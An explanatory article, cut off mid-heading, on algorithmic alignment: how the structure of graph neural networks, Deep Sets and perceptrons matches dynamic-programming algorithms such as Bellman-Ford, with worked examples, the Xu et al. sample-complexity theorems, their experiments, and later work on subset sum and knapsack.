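# Algorithmic Alignment: How a Network's Structure Affects Which Dynamic-Programming Algorithms It Learns

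## Dynamic programming, Bellman-Ford and message-passing networks

A neural network is algorithmically aligned with an algorithm to the degree that it can reproduce the algorithm using few learned parts, each easy to learn. In *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?* (2019), Xu, Li and colleagues introduced the term and argued that a well-aligned network needs fewer training examples than one whose parts match nothing in the algorithm. Their main example is a graph neural network learning the Bellman-Ford algorithm for shortest paths.

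"Alignment" here means that a network's structure matches an algorithm's, not that an AI system follows human values or does what its programmers intended.

A network may learn to search through possible plans even if nobody built it to. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) hypothesize that the network's architecture strongly affects whether this happens. Algorithmic alignment interests researchers who study learned planning because it offers a way to study that effect on algorithms simple enough to write down in full.

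### Dynamic programming

Dynamic programming (DP) solves a problem by combining stored answers to smaller subproblems. Xu and colleagues write it in a general form:

$$\text{Answer}[k][i] = \text{Update}\big(\{\text{Answer}[k-1][j] : j = 1, \dots, n\}\big)$$

The index i identifies a subproblem, and k counts rounds of computation. Each round computes a new answer for every i from the previous round's answers. Different problems use the same loop with different Update functions.

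The lecture notes for Stanford CS161, an algorithms course, name two properties that make a problem well suited to dynamic programming. The first is optimal substructure, which means that the best solution consists of best solutions to smaller problems. If the shortest route from home to the office passes the station, its first leg is the shortest route from home to the station, since a shorter leg would shorten the whole route. The second is overlapping subproblems, which means that the same smaller problem comes up repeatedly. Many routes pass the station, so an algorithm can save work by computing the distance to it once and reusing the answer.

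Some problems that don't resemble route-finding also fit this form. One visual-reasoning dataset shows a scene of scattered objects and asks which object is K jumps from a given one, jumping to the closest object each time. To find the object k jumps away, Xu and colleagues take the object one jump away and look up the stored answer for k − 1 jumps from there. Value iteration, a planning method that computes the long-run value of every state, also fits the form.

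### Bellman-Ford by hand

The shortest-path problem starts with a directed graph, which is a set of nodes joined by one-way edges. Each edge has a weight that represents its length. The task is to find the length of the shortest path from one node, the source, to every other node.

Bellman-Ford keeps one number for each node, the length of the best path found so far. It starts with 0 at the source and infinity everywhere else. Then it repeats the relaxation step, which looks at every edge coming into a node, adds the edge's weight to the distance stored at the other end, and takes the smallest result. Erickson (2016), in *Shortest Paths*, a textbook chapter, states the algorithm as a DP recurrence that also lets a node keep its old value:

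$$\text{dist}_k(v) = \min\Big(\text{dist}_{k-1}(v),\ \min_{u \to v}\big(\text{dist}_{k-1}(u) + w(u \to v)\big)\Big)$$

An example graph has a source s, three other nodes a, b and c, and five edges: s→a with weight 4, s→b with weight 1, b→a with weight 2, a→c with weight 1, and b→c with weight 5. The distances from s change as follows.

| Round | s | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
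| 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | ∞ |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

In round 1, only the source has a finite distance, so a and b get the weights of their direct edges from the source, and c's distance stays infinite. In round 2, a's distance drops from 4 to 3 because the path through b has length 1 + 2 = 3. The distance to c becomes 5, the smaller of 4 + 1 = 5 through a and 1 + 5 = 6 through b. This calculation uses a's old distance of 4 because the rule allows only distances from the round before. In round 3, a's new distance reduces the distance to c to 3 + 1 = 4.

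After k rounds, each stored number is the length of the shortest path that uses at most k edges. The shortest path to c, s→b→a→c, has three edges, so c needs three rounds. In a graph of V nodes without negative cycles (loops whose weights sum to less than zero), no shortest path needs more than V − 1 edges, so V − 1 rounds always suffice.

Most textbooks present a slightly different version, which overwrites each distance as soon as it finds a shorter one. Erickson shows that this version is also correct and may approach the true distances sooner. On the example graph, it finishes in a single sweep if it takes the five edges in the order listed above. The version in the table is a better comparison for a neural network, because a network layer also computes all its new values at once from the previous layer's values.

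### Perceptrons, Deep Sets and graph neural networks

The basic learned component is the multi-layer perceptron (MLP). It takes a list of numbers x and alternates between multiplying by a matrix of adjustable weights and applying a fixed nonlinear function σ, commonly the function that replaces negative numbers by zero (ReLU):

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_L\,\sigma(W_{L-1}\,\sigma(\cdots \sigma(W_1 x)))$$

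Training adjusts the matrices, usually by gradient descent, which changes them in small steps that reduce the error on the training examples. To give a perceptron a whole graph, we have to join all the nodes' and edges' numbers into one list. The order of that list is arbitrary, but a reordered list is a different input to the network, and the formula doesn't mark which numbers belong to the same node.

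Deep Sets, a design from 2017, removes the dependence on order. It applies one perceptron to each object separately, adds up the results, and applies a second perceptron to the total:

$$y = g\Big(\sum_{i \in S} f(x_i)\Big)$$

Here S is the set of objects, x_i is the vector describing object i, f is the first perceptron and g is the second. The order of the objects doesn't affect the sum, so it doesn't affect the answer either. The drawback is that g has to make any comparison between two objects after the sum has merged them.

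A graph neural network (GNN) brings the comparison forward. It keeps a vector h for each node and updates it repeatedly from the vectors of the node's neighbours. Xu and colleagues use a version that treats every pair of objects as connected:

$$h_s^{(k)} = \sum_{t \in S} \text{MLP}_1^{(k)}\big(h_s^{(k-1)}, h_t^{(k-1)}\big), \qquad h_S = \text{MLP}_2\Big(\sum_{s \in S} h_s^{(K)}\Big)$$

After K rounds, the second formula turns the node vectors into one answer. Joshi (2025), in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, gives the more general recipe in three steps: construct a message for each edge, aggregate the messages that arrive at each node, and update the node's vector. Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, let the edge weight enter as well. Put together, for a node u with neighbours v:

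$$h_u^{(k)} = \phi\Big(h_u^{(k-1)},\ \bigoplus_{v \in N(u)} \psi\big(h_v^{(k-1)}, h_u^{(k-1)}, w(v,u)\big)\Big)$$

The functions ψ and φ are modules, which are learned parts, usually small perceptrons, that the network applies as units. The network applies the same ψ to every edge of the graph. The aggregator ⊕ is an operation, such as sum, maximum or minimum, whose result doesn't depend on the order of the messages.

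This update has the same structure as the relaxation step. The Gradient's *Neural algorithmic reasoning* matches the stored distance, the addition of the edge weight and the choice of the best neighbour to parts of the network. Erickson's recurrence has a counterpart to φ.

| Bellman-Ford | Graph neural network |
|---|---|
| Distance stored at node v | Node vector h_v |
| Length of a candidate path, dist(v) + w(v→u) | Message ψ(h_v, h_u, w) |
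| Minimum over incoming edges | Aggregator ⊕ |
| Keeping the old distance if it is smaller | Update φ |
| One round | One layer |

A message-passing network can run Bellman-Ford exactly if its weights are set by hand. Each node vector is a single number, with a very large number standing in for infinity, and the aggregator takes the minimum. The message module then only has to add two of its inputs, which a single matrix multiplication can do. The update module has to return the smaller of two numbers p and q, which it can compute as p − ReLU(p − q). A network with this architecture therefore only has to learn two simple functions, because the architecture supplies the rest of the algorithm.

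The match is looser for the network that Xu and colleagues trained, since it sums its messages. A sum can still approximate a minimum, because −ln Σ e^(−x) is a smooth approximation to the smallest x. For the three values that node c compares in round 3 (its old 5, and the candidates 4 and 6), the approximation gives 3.59. Multiplying the values by 10 and then dividing the result by 10 brings it to 4.00. But the modules then have to learn exponentials and logarithms as well as the addition.

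### The transformer

The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, also fits this scheme. It works on a sequence of items called tokens, which in a language model are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each. Its central operation, attention, updates token i with a weighted average over all the tokens:

$$\sum_{j} w_{ij}\, W_V h_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(W_Q h_i \cdot W_K h_j)}{\sum_{j'} \exp(W_Q h_i \cdot W_K h_{j'})}$$

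The matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V are learned. The weight w_ij measures how much token j matters to token i, and the weights for each i add up to one. The layer then adds the weighted average to the old vector, rescales the sum and passes it through a perceptron. In practice, the layer computes several such averages, called attention heads, in parallel.

Joshi treats the weighted vector from token j as a message, the sum over j as the aggregator and the perceptron as the update, which makes a transformer a GNN on a graph that connects every token to every other. *X-LogSMask* (2026) states this as a theorem about the standard encoder layer, where every token can attend to all the others. Language models that predict the next token usually restrict attention to earlier tokens, which removes about half the connections.

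For shortest paths, a transformer differs considerably from an ordinary GNN in both its connections and its aggregator. A GNN's connections are the edges of the problem's graph, whereas a transformer connects everything, so its input has to include the edges and training has to produce attention weights that respect them. Attention always takes an average with positive weights, which is larger than the smallest value unless all the values are equal. If the attention scores were minus the candidate lengths, node c in round 3 would get 4.42 from the values 5, 4 and 6, and it would approach 4 only as the differences between the scores grew.

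### Representing is not learning

Xu and colleagues prove two propositions showing that a perceptron can express the shortest-path algorithm, so a lack of expressive power does not explain why it fails at shortest paths. The first is that a GNN of any depth can approximate, to any accuracy, any continuous, order-independent function of a set of at most N objects with bounded features. The proof lets the message module ignore one of its two inputs, which turns the GNN into Deep Sets, for which earlier work had already established the result. The second is that for every GNN there is a perceptron that can represent all the functions the GNN can. This perceptron contains a separate copy of the message module for every pair of objects in every round.

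The three networks are therefore equally expressive on order-independent functions of this kind. For sets of a fixed size, the argument extends to the transformer without its rescaling step, because attention with equal weights is a plain average and can replace the sum in Deep Sets. But the networks compute these functions differently. With ten objects, the perceptron needs 100 copies of the message module per round, counting each object's pairing with itself. Nothing in its structure lets the copies share what they learn, whereas the GNN trains a single module on all 100 pairs.

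An experiment by Xu and colleagues separates what a network can represent from what it learns from examples. Each example was a collection of 25 treasures, and the networks had to give the difference in value between the most and least valuable. The researchers tuned every model until it fitted its 50,000 training examples perfectly. On new examples, Deep Sets reached 96% accuracy and the perceptron 9%. When the researchers sorted the treasures by value beforehand, the perceptron's accuracy rose to 100%, because it then only had to subtract one fixed entry of the list from another. The perceptron could also represent the unsorted function and had fitted the training data, but it did not learn the right function from those examples. Xu and colleagues therefore attribute differences in test accuracy to generalization.

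That inference depends on the conditions of the propositions, which concern sets of limited size in which every object can exchange messages with every other. Ordinary GNNs are limited on sparse graphs, where messages travel only along the given edges. Jegelka notes in *Representational Power of Graph Neural Networks* that they can tell graphs apart no better than a classical procedure, the one-dimensional Weisfeiler-Lehman test. For example, if the nodes carry no distinguishing features, such a network cannot tell a ring of six nodes from two separate triangles, because every node has exactly two identical neighbours. Wittig and colleagues prove that standard message-passing networks cannot learn a wide range of algorithmic tasks, so more training data would not help in those cases.

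### Five questions about a network and an algorithm

"The network can do Bellman-Ford" may mean any of five things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the next.

1. Can the network represent the algorithm? This asks only whether suitable weights exist. The hand-set weights above settle it for a GNN with a minimum aggregator and enough rounds.

2. Can it learn the algorithm from few examples? The measure is sample complexity, the number of training examples needed to reach a given error with a given probability. Algorithmic alignment was proposed as an answer to this question, and its guarantee covers test inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training inputs.

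3. Does what it learned extend to larger inputs? Bellman-Ford works on a thousand nodes exactly as it does on four. A network trained on small graphs may not, and Wittig and colleagues observe that most existing guarantees offer little insight into larger or differently structured graphs. Their own theorems do reach graphs of arbitrary size, for suitable algorithms, carefully chosen training sets and a penalty that limits how sharply the network's output can change with its input.

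4. Does the network carry out the algorithm internally? Correct outputs leave this open. The Gradient warns that GNNs can easily pick up "clever hacks" that suit the training inputs and sidestep the procedure. To find out, one has to look inside, as Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did with a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Earlier work had found that the network plays better when it gets extra computation, which suggests planning but does not establish it. Bush and colleagues decoded the intended box movements from the network's internal state, then altered that state and found that they could steer the play.

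5. Can the network find the algorithm unaided? Much of the research gives training a good deal of help, either a module built for the purpose or hints, which are labels for the algorithm's intermediate states. The Sokoban network had neither. It was a generic recurrent network that learned from reward. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) shows how far apart the answers can lie for a single architecture. It constructs a transformer of k layers that performs depth-first search, following one path as far as it goes before backing up, with a look-ahead of 1 + 2^(k−3). That comes to 9 for six layers and 33 for eight. It also proves that gradient-based training can reach this construction, but the proof relies on training data containing suitably curated worked steps, so it leaves open whether training on answers alone would get there.

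## The definition of algorithmic alignment and its sample-complexity theorem

Xu and colleagues wanted a theory that uses a network's structure to predict failures like the perceptron's on the treasure task. To turn algorithmic alignment into a theorem, they needed a measure of how hard each step of an algorithm is to learn and an argument that the whole algorithm is easy to learn if its steps are.

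### The definition

The measure comes from PAC learning (short for "probably approximately correct"), a standard framework in learning theory. A learning procedure 𝒜, which here means a network together with its training method, receives M examples. Each example pairs a random input x from a distribution 𝒟 with the correct answer g(x). From these examples the procedure produces a function f. The target g is (M, ε, δ)-learnable if f is nearly always close to right on new inputs from 𝒟:

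$$\mathbb{P}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\lVert f(x) - g(x) \rVert < \epsilon\big] > 1 - \delta$$

The sample complexity, written C(g, ε, δ), is the smallest M for which this holds.

Now take a network with n modules and choose n functions f₁, …, fₙ, one for each module. These functions *generate* g if the network computes g when each fᵢ takes the place of module i. The network (M, ε, δ)-algorithmically aligns with g if some functions generate g and the modules have learning procedures 𝒜ᵢ such that

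$$n \cdot \max_i\, C_{\mathcal{A}_i}(f_i, \epsilon, \delta) \le M$$

A small M means the network matches the algorithm well. Because the definition takes a maximum, every module counts as if it were as hard to learn as the hardest one. Giving most modules trivial functions to learn therefore doesn't lower M if one module still has a hard one.

For shortest paths, the GNN that Xu and colleagues use has a separate message module for each round and one module for the final answer, so with seven rounds, n = 8. Each module has to learn at most about one relaxation step. A single perceptron has n = 1, but it has to learn the whole computation as one function. The GNN is the better match if eight times the number of samples needed to learn its hardest step is less than the number the perceptron needs.

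The definition names a target function g but represents the algorithm only through the choice of f₁, …, fₙ. Two algorithms for the same g can therefore give very different values of M for the same network. Xu and colleagues compare finding the best choice to finding an object's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it, which no general procedure can compute. But the theory doesn't require the best choice, since any choice with a reasonably small M gives a valid bound.

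### What a perceptron learns cheaply

To put a number on M, we need the sample complexity of a perceptron module. Xu and colleagues extend an earlier result about very wide two-layer perceptrons that start from random weights and train by gradient descent for long enough. Their Theorem 3.5 covers targets that are sums of powers,

$$g(x) = \sum_j \alpha_j\,(\beta_j \cdot x)^{p_j},$$

where each exponent is either 1 or an even number. For a target with a single output, the number of examples that suffices is of the order of

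$$\frac{\sum_j p_j\,|\alpha_j|\,\lVert \beta_j \rVert^{p_j} + \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

Each term of the target adds to the sample-complexity bound, and it adds more if it has a high exponent, a large coefficient or a long vector β. Subtracting one number from another is a single term with β = (1, −1), which contributes √2, about 1.4. Squaring the difference contributes 2 × 2 = 4. The small contribution from subtraction fits the perceptron's perfect score on the sorted treasures.

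Xu and colleagues conclude from the bound that no module should have to learn a "for loop", meaning a step that repeats an operation over many objects. This rule is looser than the theorem. Summing one number from each of 25 objects is a loop, but it is also a single linear term that contributes only √25 = 5. A loop makes the bound large when it repeats a nonlinear operation, because each repetition then contributes its own term. Nesting increases the bound even more. If every round of an algorithm were a polynomial of degree 2, composing seven rounds would give a polynomial of degree 2⁷ = 128, and the bound contains the exponent both as a factor and as the power of ‖β‖.

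A minimum is not a polynomial, so the theorem applies to the relaxation step only through an approximation. Xu and colleagues don't work out M for Bellman-Ford. They judge that a GNN matches the algorithm well by comparing the two structures, as in the table of the previous section.

### From easy modules to an easy network

Theorem 3.6 connects the modules to the whole. If a network and a target (M, ε, δ)-align, then the network learns the target from M examples, with an error of order ε and a failure probability of order δ. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

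- Algorithm stability. Small changes in the training inputs change the learned function only slightly. If no training input moves by more than d, no output of the learned function moves by more than L₀d.
- Sequential learning. Training fits the modules one at a time, in order. Each module receives the outputs of the trained modules before it, but its labels are the correct values for that step.
- Lipschitz modules. A learned module magnifies an error in its input by at most a factor L₁.

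The proof follows the error from module to module. Suppose that the inputs to a module are wrong by at most e. At test time the module passes on an error of up to L₁e. It also learned from inputs that were wrong by e, which by stability adds up to L₀e. Its own learning error adds ε. The output is therefore wrong by at most

$$(L_0 + L_1)\,e + \epsilon$$

If e is a constant times ε, so is this, and the argument can move on to the next module.

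The constants can be large, though. With L₀ + L₁ = 2, the bound on the error starts at ε, grows to 3ε and 7ε, and reaches 255ε at the eighth module. Summing ten messages can multiply the error by another factor of ten in every round. Taking their minimum would not, because the error in the minimum is no larger than the largest error among the ten messages. The phrase "of order ε" leaves out these factors because the theorem treats the number of objects and the Lipschitz constants as fixed, so the guarantee is weak for a long computation over many objects.

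Corollary 3.7 applies both theorems to a small example. Each of ℓ objects carries a single number, and the target is the sum of squared differences over all pairs:

$$g(S) = \sum_{i,j} (X_i - X_j)^2$$

A one-round GNN has to learn only (x − y)², because its architecture computes the sum. The formula above gives a value of 4 for this function. A perceptron that receives all the numbers in a list has to learn the term for every pair. Ten objects form 100 ordered pairs. Ten of these pair an object with itself, so their terms are zero, and the other 90 contribute 4 each, for a total of 360. The perceptron's bound is larger by a factor of order ℓ², or roughly 100 for ten objects.

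This factor depends on a way of counting errors that favors the GNN. The GNN adds up 100 outputs of its module, so an error of ε in each can become an error of 100ε in the answer. The proof includes a remark about this but leaves it out of the comparison, on the ground that the perceptron incurs the same accumulated error. But the perceptron learns the total directly, so its bound already applies to the error in the total. To guarantee an equally accurate total, the GNN's module would have to be 100 times as accurate. Since the bound grows with 1/ε², this would multiply the GNN's bound by 10,000 and make it larger than the perceptron's. Even if the errors had random signs and largely cancelled, the module would have to be ten times as accurate, which would multiply its bound by 100 and eliminate the advantage. The corollary compares the samples needed to learn one pair's term with those needed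 to learn the sum, each to the same error. It does not compare the two networks at the same final accuracy, so evidence of a practical advantage has to come from experiments.

### Four experiments

Xu and colleagues tested the theory on four tasks of increasing complexity. They trained the networks on final answers alone and tuned every model to fit its training set perfectly.

The treasure valuation in the previous section was the simplest of the four tasks. Deep Sets matches it well, because its sum over objects can approximate a maximum or a minimum. The perceptron's 9% accuracy is no better than a network would get by always answering 97. When 25 whole numbers from 0 to 100 are drawn at random, 97 is the most common difference between the largest and the smallest, occurring about 9% of the time.

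In the next task, each treasure again had a colour and a location given by eight coordinates, and the network had to name the colours of the two treasures furthest apart. After training on 60,000 examples, GNNs scored above 90% and Deep Sets scored 21%. Always naming the same pair of colours would score at most about 6%, so Deep Sets learned something but did not learn to solve the task.

Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that no sum f(x) + f(y) can equal a comparison g(x, y) that is zero exactly when x = y, as a distance is. Setting y = x would give 2f(x) = 0 for every x, so f, and therefore g, would be zero everywhere. Deep Sets can still represent the answer, but its second perceptron has to learn the comparisons for all 300 pairs, whereas a GNN applies the same module to each pair.

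The third task is a shortest-path problem in the form of a game. A trainer starts at level 0 in a world with ten monsters, one at each level from 1 to 10, and has to defeat a particular monster at the lowest total cost. The trainer can challenge only monsters above their current level, and takes on the location and level of each monster they defeat. A fight costs the distance travelled (horizontal plus vertical) times the difference in level. Suppose the trainer starts at (0, 0), a level-1 monster is at (1, 1), and the level-3 target is at (5, 5). Going straight to the target costs 10 × 3 = 30. Defeating the level-1 monster first brings the total to 2 × 1 + 8 × 2 = 18. The networks were not given the cost rule and had to learn it from 200,000 games, whose best routes had three to seven steps.

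Only GNNs with at least four rounds generalized well, reaching 94% accuracy with four rounds and 95% with seven. When Xu and colleagues increased the training set from 40,000 to 80,000 games, the four-round GNN's accuracy rose by 23 percentage points and that of Deep Sets rose by 0.2. This comparison is the most direct evidence for the theory because it measures how much additional examples improve accuracy.

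The success with four rounds was a surprise, since Bellman-Ford needs seven for a path of seven steps. Xu and colleagues explain it with a faster algorithm. One search works forwards from the trainer while another works backwards from the target, and at the end the algorithm picks the best meeting point:

$$\min_u \big\{\text{distance}_s[k][u] + \text{distance}_t[k][u]\big\}$$

After k rounds, each search has computed the shortest distances over at most k steps, so together they cover paths of up to 2k steps, and four rounds are enough for paths of eight steps. The GNN can implement this algorithm because a node's vector can hold the distances from both searches and the final module combines all the nodes.

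In simulated physics, too, the number of rounds needed depends on the task. Rigid bodies change course only when they collide, so a DP algorithm can step from one collision to the next. Xu and colleagues argue that one round is enough if no object collides more than once between two frames of the data, and that more collisions require more rounds.

The last task was subset sum, which asks whether some of the given numbers add up to zero. Each example had six whole numbers between −200 and 200, and half of the 40,000 training examples had the answer yes. Xu and colleagues predicted that GNNs would fail and designed a network that should not, Neural Exhaustive Search. It lists every subset τ of the numbers, reads each one with an LSTM (a recurrent network that takes in a sequence one item at a time), and keeps the largest result in each position:

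$$\text{MLP}_2\Big(\max_{\tau \subseteq S}\ \text{MLP}_1\big(\text{LSTM}(\tau)\big)\Big)$$

Neural Exhaustive Search reached 98% accuracy, and the other models did much worse. Its modules only have to learn whether a list of numbers adds up to zero. The search over subsets is built into the architecture, and the number of non-empty subsets roughly doubles with each additional number, from 63 for six numbers to more than a million for twenty.

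### Upper bounds, missing labels and the choice of algorithm

The experiments matched the theory's predictions, but the theorems support those predictions less firmly than the results suggest. An upper bound gives a sufficient number of examples, so the perceptron's large bound does not show that it needs that many, and a better analysis might lower it. Proving that a badly matched network needs many examples would require a lower bound, which Xu and colleagues do not provide. Theorem 3.5 also applies to perceptrons with two very wide layers, while those compared with the GNNs in the experiments had 4, 8 or 16 hidden layers. Their failure is an experimental finding, for which the theory offers one explanation.

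The sequential-learning assumption is the furthest from ordinary practice. It gives each module the correct intermediate values, which amounts to having hints for every step, whereas the networks in the experiments were trained only on final answers. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the analysis of end-to-end training to future work. The choice of labels affects which algorithm the network learns. A network that closely fits labels for every relaxation step has to compute something close to Bellman-Ford's intermediate distances, but one trained only on final answers may compute anything that leads to the right total.

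In the monster game, the definition doesn't settle which algorithm the network learned. Xu and colleagues first matched the GNN with Bellman-Ford, found that the GNN needed only four rounds, and then matched it with the two-ended search. The definition allows both matches because it accepts any functions that generate the target. The accuracies are consistent with any algorithm that finishes in four rounds, and nobody examined the network to see which one it was running.

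The theory is better at predicting success than failure because theorists are free to choose the algorithm. They can predict success by finding one algorithm whose steps suit the modules, but to predict failure they have to rule out every such algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. Even then, failure would not be certain, because the theorem gives no lower bound on the number of samples needed. In practice, researchers predict failure when the algorithms they know do not fit, as they did for subset sum.

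### Subset sum does have a dynamic program

Xu and colleagues argue that subset sum is NP-hard, that DP cannot solve NP-hard problems, and that a GNN therefore cannot learn subset sum from few examples. No known algorithm solves an NP-hard problem in time polynomial in the length of the input, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. If they are right, no dynamic program can solve the general problem in polynomial time, but slower ones can still solve it. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues, 2026) lists a dynamic program for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through k cities and is also NP-hard. The program takes on the order of k²2ᵏ operations.

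Subset sum has a more practical one. Let can[i][c] record whether some of the first i numbers add up to c. Then

$$\text{can}[i][c] = \text{can}[i-1][c]\ \text{ or }\ \text{can}[i-1][c - x_i],$$

because a subset either leaves out the i-th number or includes it (a little bookkeeping excludes the empty subset). The table needs a column for every possible total. Thirty numbers between −200 and 200 have totals between −6,000 and 6,000, so the table has about 360,000 entries, while exhaustive search has to check more than a billion subsets. Computer scientists call such an algorithm pseudo-polynomial, because its running time grows polynomially with the size of the numbers but not with how many digits they have. One more digit in every number makes the table ten times as wide.

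The network's structure is a better explanation than NP-hardness for why it fails on sets of exactly six numbers. NP-hardness is about how difficulty grows with input size, so it can't explain failure at a fixed size with at most 63 subsets to check. Each node in the GNN stands for one of the given numbers, but the dynamic program's subproblems are the possible totals. There are 2,401 of these for six numbers, and the GNN has no nodes for them. A GNN aligns with a dynamic program only if its nodes correspond to the program's subproblems. Later work that describes dynamic programming in the language of category theory makes this condition more precise.

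Požgaj, Georgiev and colleagues (2025), in *KNARsack*, gave a network nodes of the right kind for the closely related knapsack problem. Each of n items has a weight and a value, and the task is to choose the most valuable set whose total weight stays within a capacity C. The dynamic program fills in a table row by row:

$$\text{dp}[i][c] = \max\big(\text{dp}[i-1][c],\ \text{dp}[i-1][c - w_i] + v_i\big)$$

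Suppose the first item has weight 2 and value 3, and the second has weight 3 and value 4. With a capacity of 5, leaving out the second item gives 3. Taking it leaves a capacity of 2, which is enough for the first item, so the total is 3 + 4 = 7. A second table records that the algorithm took the item. The algorithm recovers the chosen set by reading these decisions backwards, starting from the last item at full capacity.

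Požgaj and colleagues trained a separate network for each phase. The first has a node for every capacity from 0 to C and processes one item per step. Its training labels are the correct rows of both tables after each item. The second takes the predicted decisions as input and selects the items. Training a single network for both phases was too unstable.

Three choices in the design turned out to matter:

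- Each edge of the first network carries a label for the distance between its two capacities. An item of weight 3 connects capacity 5 with capacity 2, so the label tells the network which old entry to read. Požgaj and colleagues call this crucial for successful training.
- The best version of the first network is homogeneous, which means that multiplying all the item values by a positive number multiplies its predicted table values by the same number. With an ordinary network, the predictions fell short when the totals exceeded those seen in training.
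- The second network does not receive the item values. When it had them, it generalized worse, which Požgaj and colleagues attribute to a shortcut that avoids reading the decision table.

The networks trained on at most 16 items and capacities of at most 16. The table below gives the share of test cases in which the network chose exactly the right set. "Direct" is a network of the same general kind that predicts the set from the inputs without hints. In the subset-sum version, the network has to reach a given positive target that replaces the capacity.

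| Items | Capacity or target | Knapsack, direct | Knapsack, with table | Subset sum, direct | Subset sum, with table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 38.5% | 90.1% | 35.4% | 100% |
| 64 | 16 | 3.1% | 61.5% | 38.0% | 99.0% |
| 32 | 32 | 0% | 51.0% | 36.5% | 54.2% |
| 16 | 64 | 25.0% | 49.5% | 26.6% | 25.5% |
| 64 | 64 | 0% | 0% | 14.1% | 9.4% |

The subset-sum results contradict the claim that a GNN can't learn this problem because DP can't solve it. With a target of 16, a message-passing network that follows the dynamic program solves 99% of cases exactly when given four times as many numbers as in training. Extra numbers only add steps of the same kind, but the method fails when a larger target adds nodes. With 64 numbers and a target of 64, it does slightly worse than direct prediction. The 54.2% for 32 numbers is an average over three runs that differed widely.

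The comparison with the original experiment is loose because the tasks and the training differ. Xu and colleagues gave no hints and used a wide range of positive and negative numbers, for which the table would be far larger than the list of 63 subsets. Požgaj and colleagues used small targets and supplied the correct intermediate tables, which brings their method close to the sequential training that Theorem 3.6 assumes. Their network also needed the distance labels and did better without information that the algorithm would have ignored, so matching nodes to subproblems was not enough to make the method work.

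### What later theory changes

*Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues, 2026) trains only on the hints that Theorem 3.6 assumes are available. The training examples are the algorithm's individual instructions, written in binary, and include no graphs. Many separately trained perceptrons learn the instructions, and the GNN uses the average of their outputs as its update. A threshold then turns every output into 0 or 1. This prevents the build-up of errors that weakens Theorem 3.6, because it removes any error too small to cross the threshold before the next step.

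For Bellman-Ford, they prove that the average of enough infinitely wide perceptrons trained in this way runs the algorithm without error, with a probability as close to 1 as desired. The result holds for connected graphs without negative weights in which no node has more than D neighbours. If the network stores its numbers with l bits, a graph can have up to 2ˡ − 1 nodes, and the training set needs on the order of l × D² instructions. Doubling the size of the graph, for example from 1,023 nodes to 2,047, therefore adds only one bit.

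Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues compare this with an earlier construction of the same type for ordinary feedforward networks, which has to encode the entire graph in one input vector. The number of instructions in that earlier construction grows at least in proportion to the number of nodes, because different nodes may need their own instructions. This is a clearer case of the advantage that Corollary 3.7 was meant to show, since both constructions are designed for exact execution and the comparison no longer depends on how errors add up. The comparison still covers only two constructions, and some other way of training a feedforward network might need fewer examples.

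The researchers estimate that even a simple algorithm that spreads a message through a graph can require averaging over thousands of perceptrons, and it was the only algorithm they could feasibly train. The network also doesn't discover any of the algorithm itself, because the researchers write out every instruction in advance.

The earlier result that a perceptron, though badly matched to these algorithms, can represent whatever a GNN represents left open how large the perceptron has to be. Kratsios and colleagues address this by writing algorithms as circuits of elementary operations and translating each circuit into a neural network, gate by gate. The standard dynamic program for the distances between all pairs of k nodes takes on the order of k³ operations, or about a thousand for ten nodes. It needs only additions and minimums, which a ReLU network can compute exactly. A bound on network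 size based only on the smoothness of the distance function grows like ε^(−ck²) as the permitted error ε shrinks, where c is a constant. The bound from the circuit grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, although for circuits in general it also contains a factor that can grow exponentially with their depth.

A perceptron that contains the whole loop of a shortest-path algorithm can therefore be quite small. When training fails to find it, the cause must be the training or the data. Kratsios and colleagues conclude that approximation power is "a baseline rather than a differentiator" and that comparisons between architectures should consider factors such as inductive bias (the kinds of functions a network tends to learn) and optimization. Their bounds exclude training time and their theorems don't cover learning from examples, so they don't explain why training fails. For GNNs, Wittig and colleagues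 point to newer analyses of learnability that use the VC dimension and covering numbers, two standard measures of how rich a family of functions is.

*Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) uses the term for a property of trained networks instead of architectures. It considers algorithms that repeatedly apply a local rule z to a graph. A network is aligned with a set of such rules if, for each rule, a weighted sum of the network's internal features gives the algorithm's result on every input:

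$$\langle w, \varphi(x) \rangle = \mathcal{A}[z](x), \qquad \lVert w \rVert \le \tau$$

Here φ(x) is the network's internal vector for the input x, and τ limits how large the weights w may be. Researchers could look for this property in any network, including one without a module for each step. The definition applies to a network that is already trained, though, so it doesn't predict which architectures will acquire the property or how many examples they will need.

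## Which parts of a network must match the algorithm

The claim that GNNs match dynamic programming is too general to help a designer choose which GNN to build. Dudzik and Veličković (2022), in *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers*, point out that Xu and colleagues supported it with a single example, Bellman-Ford, and that researchers then had to design special GNNs for one class of algorithms after another. A network can match a dynamic program in three separate respects: where it stores its state, how it forms messages from that state, and how it combines incoming messages. The GNN that failed at subset sum, for example, had nowhere to store answers for the possible totals.

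Dudzik and Veličković treat a dynamic program as a computation on a graph of subproblems, where an edge runs from one subproblem to another if the answer to the first helps to answer the second. The program expands a subproblem into the ones it depends on, scores their answers, and recombines the scores into a new answer. In a GNN, expansion determines the nodes and edges, scoring corresponds to the message module, and recombining corresponds to the aggregator. Bellman-Ford is unusually easy because its graph of subproblems is the input graph, so a GNN that runs on the input has a node for each subproblem before training starts.

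### One formula, two kinds of arithmetic

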